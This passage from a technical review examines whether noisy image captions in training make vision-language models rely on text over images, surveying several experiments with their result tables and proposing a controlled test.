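The main objection is that most training on captions doesn't reward a model for estimating how reliable they are. To learn how often text is wrong, a model has to use the text to predict something else and sometimes fail. CLIP is trained only to match captions with images, and a captioner is trained only to produce captions. A captioner trained on mismatched pairs learns that web pages often put unrelated text beside a photo. That affects the captions it writes but doesn't necessarily affect how far it relies on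 a statement in a user's prompt.

A partial exception is a captioner trained on randomly swapped captions, which learns to ignore the photo once a caption's opening words don't fit it. Such noise would teach a model to follow text more when text and image conflict, the opposite of what the reliability hypothesis predicts. It isn't known whether this behavior carries over from completing captions to answering questions.

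Image generators differ because they take the caption as input and have to use it. In *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion*, Dufour, Besnier and colleagues (2024) trained generators with an additional input, a score for how well each caption fits its image. They measured the fit with a CLIP-type model, sorted the pairs into eight equal-sized groups, and gave each group a score from 0 to 1.

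Users of the finished generator set the score. With a high score, the prompt "An armchair in the shape of an avocado" produced an avocado-shaped armchair. As the score fell, the images first lost the avocado features and then stopped looking like chairs. In a version trained on ImageNet photos with some deliberately wrong category labels, images generated with a score of 0 matched the requested category no more often than chance.

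Keeping the badly matched pairs and labeling them this way also worked better than discarding them. On a version of FID (lower is better), the small version of the generator scored 69.4, compared with 85.8 for a generator trained without the lowest three groups and 91.9 for one trained on all the pairs without these labels.

These results support part of the hypothesis: a model can learn to follow text only as far as the text's quality warrants, if it uses the text in training and has a signal of that quality. But the signal was a score from a CLIP-type model, which could rate a photo of an alpaca captioned "llama" highly. Dufour and colleagues also didn't vary the overall share of bad captions, which is what the calculation is about.

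### Three indirect routes

Caption noise could still indirectly affect how much a vision-language model trusts text. Many of these models take their image encoder from a CLIP-type model, and noisy captions make that encoder weaker. The model then gets poorer evidence from the image, so it follows the text more often when the two conflict, even if the weight it gives text stays the same. Pan and colleagues produced the same effect by blurring images, and *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for counting. As the number of objects in a picture rose, models stopped correcting prompts that gave the wrong number.

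A second route is through documents that interleave text and images, such as the whole web pages that some developers train models on. A page might call a jacket yellow, show a photo of it and then mention the color again. Both the first mention and the photo help predict the later word, so the model has to use text as evidence. If the earlier text on such pages is sometimes wrong and the later text agrees with the photo, the model can learn to prefer the photo.

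The third route is instruction tuning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. Many of these examples include a passage that the answer should be based on. This could teach a model to trust the text in its prompt, regardless of what it learned from captions.

### How inconsistent documents change a language model

The closest controlled experiment on the second route used only text. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied what determines whether a language model uses what it has memorized or what its prompt contains. They invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study, and trained small models from scratch on short biographies of them.

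They tested three abilities: recalling facts about these people, reading facts about new people from a passage, and answering when a passage contradicted a memorized fact. They then changed the training documents one property at a time.

When each document described a person only once, the models learned to recall facts but not to read them from a passage. When each document described the same person twice in different words, the models learned both, because they could predict the second description from the first. But when a passage contradicted a fact they had memorized, these models nearly always followed the passage, even if they had memorized the fact with high confidence.

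The team then replaced facts in the first description with random alternatives and left the second description correct. Altering just 1% of the facts changed the outcome. The models still followed the passage early in training, but they came to prefer memory as their recall improved. In Kim and colleagues' explanation, copying from the first description could be right at most 99% of the time, so memory became more reliable once its accuracy passed that level.

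The design suggests another reason why so little noise mattered. In the clean documents, the passage and the model's memory never disagreed about a well-learned fact, so these documents could not teach the model how to resolve a conflict. In the altered documents, the second description always matched memory, so a 1% error rate gave the model a few examples of conflict, all resolved in favor of memory. If this is right, what a model learns depends less on how often text is wrong than on which source is right when text and memory disagree.

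The noise also had a cost, because the models became worse at reading facts about new people. The team could prevent much of this loss by making some people far more common in the documents than others. Common people were easy to memorize, but rare ones still forced the model to read. The table shows accuracy on new people at the end of training:

| Facts altered | All people equally common | A few people very common |
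|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When 1% of the facts were altered and some people appeared more often than others, the models came to prefer memory for the most common people and the passage for the rarest. Without altered facts, the models kept following the passage even when frequencies were unequal. The models therefore needed repetition within documents, a little inconsistency and unequal frequencies together to make balanced use of both sources. Web text has all three, and the team warns that aggressive cleaning could remove them.

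Pythia, a set of public language models with copies saved throughout training, similarly relied on the passage early in training and more on memory later. The shift was strongest in the largest models. This agrees with the experiment, although nobody varied the noise in Pythia's training data.

The team also fine-tuned two public models on instructions, which reversed their preferences:

| Share of conflicts | Pythia-6.9B, before | Pythia-6.9B, after | OLMo-7B, before | OLMo-7B, after |
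|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 86.8% | 18.3% | 55.1% | 21.4% |
| Answer from the passage | 5.3% | 77.7% | 38.9% | 71.6% |

A late stage of training can evidently outweigh the preference from pretraining. Changing the noise in a small amount of late training data also shifted this preference. Clean documents made a model rely less on memory, and inconsistent ones made it rely more on it when its recall was confident.

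These experiments support the reliability hypothesis for conflicts between a passage and a model's memory. A conflict between text and a photo is different because the model has to compare two inputs. It can't have memorized the color of a jacket it has never encountered. Kim and colleagues' result most plausibly extends to documents that interleave text with images, and least plausibly to captions that a model only learns to write.

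### Learning more from a reliable source

A model might also learn that some kinds of text are more reliable than others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter language model in two stages.

1. In the first stage, they replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained the model on questions and answers about them. Separate documents defined each string, as in "xyz is Cleopatra". Every definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other contradicted them.
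2. In the second stage, they trained the model on definitions of new strings, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. Then they asked questions about the new strings.

The model answered more accurately about strings whose definitions had the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning of their own, so it must have learned the difference in the first stage of training. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It grew when the tag better predicted whether a definition was accurate and disappeared when the tag carried no information.

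The team also trained an image-recognition network on grids of handwritten digits, with a pattern of pixels in place of the tag, and the network again learned more from examples marked as reliable. The effect therefore doesn't depend on language, though the experiment didn't include captions.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind a string, it did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one. This doesn't fit the idea that the model had simply learned to trust the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain the result, and they have only a partial explanation of the main effect.

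If web captions work the same way, a model might learn more from captions in the style of a stock-photo site than from ones that look like keyword spam. This would reduce the harm from noise that is easy to recognize, but would do little about fluent, plausible captions in which sellers call an alpaca a llama.

However, the finding concerns what a model stores in its weights, not how it treats text in a prompt. When the definitions appeared in the prompt, the model used them normally, and the effect on later learning didn't occur. The experiments therefore give only indirect support to the idea that noise in training data affects how much a model trusts text.

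### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

Deng and colleagues changed text weight directly. They fine-tuned two vision-language models on 1,000 examples divided equally among five types: text-only tasks, questions about photos without a passage, and questions with matching, corrupted or irrelevant passages. The correct answer always agreed with the photo. The table gives accuracy on new questions about everyday photos:

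| Passage | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, after | Qwen2-VL-7B, before | Qwen2-VL-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 77.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Matching | 92.3% | 87.6% | 92.8% | 87.0% |
| Corrupted | 28.7% | 71.3% | 50.8% | 82.7% |
| Irrelevant | 79.4% | 77.3% | 83.7% | 84.0% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with corrupted passages, whereas an instruction to focus on the image had raised it only to 34.3%. After fine-tuning, both models lost about five points with matching passages, as expected if they gave text less weight.

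The improvement carried over to some other tasks. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's average accuracy with the three kinds of text rose from 46.4% to 72.3% for recognizing brands and from 51.1% to 56.2% for documents, but hardly changed for math problems. The text-only examples were important because without them, a model could learn to reject all text, including text that would have helped.

This fits the reliability hypothesis. The relevant passages in the fine-tuning data were wrong half the time, and the models learned to rely on such passages less. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the models learned to follow the photo whenever it conflicts with the passage. Fine-tuning several copies of a model with different shares of corrupted passages would help separate them. If the models had learned only the simpler rule, the share should matter little once it was above zero.

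The experiment does show that a model's trust in text is easy to change late in training, when the model has to use the text. Caption noise in pretraining would matter to users only if its effect lasted through this stage.

### Is there simply too much text?

Deng and colleagues offer a different explanation for models that follow text too readily. Vision-language models are usually built on language models, which have already trained on far more text than there are image-text examples. The team proved a theorem about this imbalance. If N is the number of text-only examples and M the number that combine images with text, the expected losses (average errors) after training stay below limits of this form:

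limit for text-only tasks = A₁ + C × M / (N + M) + D

limit for image-and-text tasks = A₂ + C × N / (N + M) + D

A₁ and A₂ are the lowest losses a model of the given design could reach on each kind of task. C is the largest possible gap between such a model's two losses, and D shrinks as the total amount of data grows. With nine text-only examples for every image-text example, the middle term is 0.1 × C for text-only tasks and 0.9 × C for image-and-text tasks. According to this argument, models therefore handle images worse than text and may come to favor text.

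The last step doesn't follow from the theorem, and Deng and colleagues say only that the imbalance is "potentially" the cause. The formulas give upper limits on the loss, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher loss. Because image-and-text tasks contain both sources, a high loss on them also doesn't show which source a model follows. Linking loss to preference requires assuming that poor training on images makes a model less confident about them, but the model could instead be confidently wrong.

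The team's results allow a rough check of whether poor vision leads models to prefer text. If it does, models with lower accuracy from images alone should follow corrupted text more often. Across the ten models tested, the correlation between image-only accuracy and how often a model follows corrupted text is −0.90 for documents, where a model has to read small print, −0.62 for math problems and −0.12 for everyday photos. The weak correlation for photos doesn't rule the explanation out, because ten models from a few families are a small sample and accuracy is an imperfect guide to confidence.

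The fine-tuning results are a bigger problem for the theorem. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples greatly reduced the models' reliance on corrupted text, even though it barely changed the ratio of text-only data to image data. The theorem assumes that a model trains on all its data at once, but developers train in stages, and the last stage can have an influence far out of proportion to its size.

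In *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) make a broader case, also blaming the greater maturity of language models and training objectives that treat language as the anchor for everything else. As evidence, they replaced the images in a multiple-choice test with white ones, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 34.9%. When they kept the images but removed the written questions, it fell to 28.7%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. A model can be expected to do badly without the question, and the test can't identify a cause in training because it changed only the model's input and not its training data.

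Some newer models also don't fit the account. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that accept text, images and sound. Each of 1,000 items had a short sentence, a picture and a recording that pointed to three different answers. Eight models chose the picture's answer more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the text's answer in 7%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the text's answer in 52% of cases. But when only the text and picture conflicted, all ten models favored the picture.

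These models presumably trained on enormous amounts of text too, so an excess of text in training doesn't always make a model prefer text. However, the wording of the question may have biased the models toward the picture. Yan and colleagues asked what each example was "mainly about", and a model could reasonably treat a picture as the main content and a one-line sentence as a caption.

### An experiment that could decide

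To test the reliability hypothesis, researchers would have to vary the errors in training text and keep everything else the same. They could train small vision-language models on the same images, starting from the same language model and frozen image encoder. One group would learn to write captions from training sets in which 0%, 5%, 15% or 30% of the captions were wrong. A second group would receive those same captions as input, along with questions whose answers people had checked against the images. A third would train on clean captions with different amounts of added text-only data.

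The explanations predict different results:

| Change in training | Text reliability | Excess of text |
|---|---|---|
| More errors in captions that the model writes | No change | No change |
| More errors in captions that the model uses as evidence | Follows text less | No change |
| More text-only data | No change | Follows text more |

If errors in written captions made a model follow text more, the likely cause would be its habit of continuing from a caption's opening words. A separate comparison could test the image encoder's role, using the CLIP image encoders that Chen, Wang and colleagues trained on data with 0% to 30% of captions swapped. Attaching each encoder to the same language model, with the same further training, would show whether noisier captions weaken the evidence from images enough to change whether the model follows the image or the text.

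Researchers could then measure evidence and weights in each model, as Barua and colleagues did, before and after instruction tuning, since tuning might erase the difference. They could also make some of the errors consistent, for example by always calling alpacas llamas, to test whether a model learns to rely less on those words alone or on other text too.

The predicted effect is large enough to detect. With ten possible answers, reducing the error rate from 30% to 5% should raise the text's log-odds by log(171 / 21), or about 2.1. That is about 70% of the average evidence Qwen3.5-4B got from an undamaged everyday photo.
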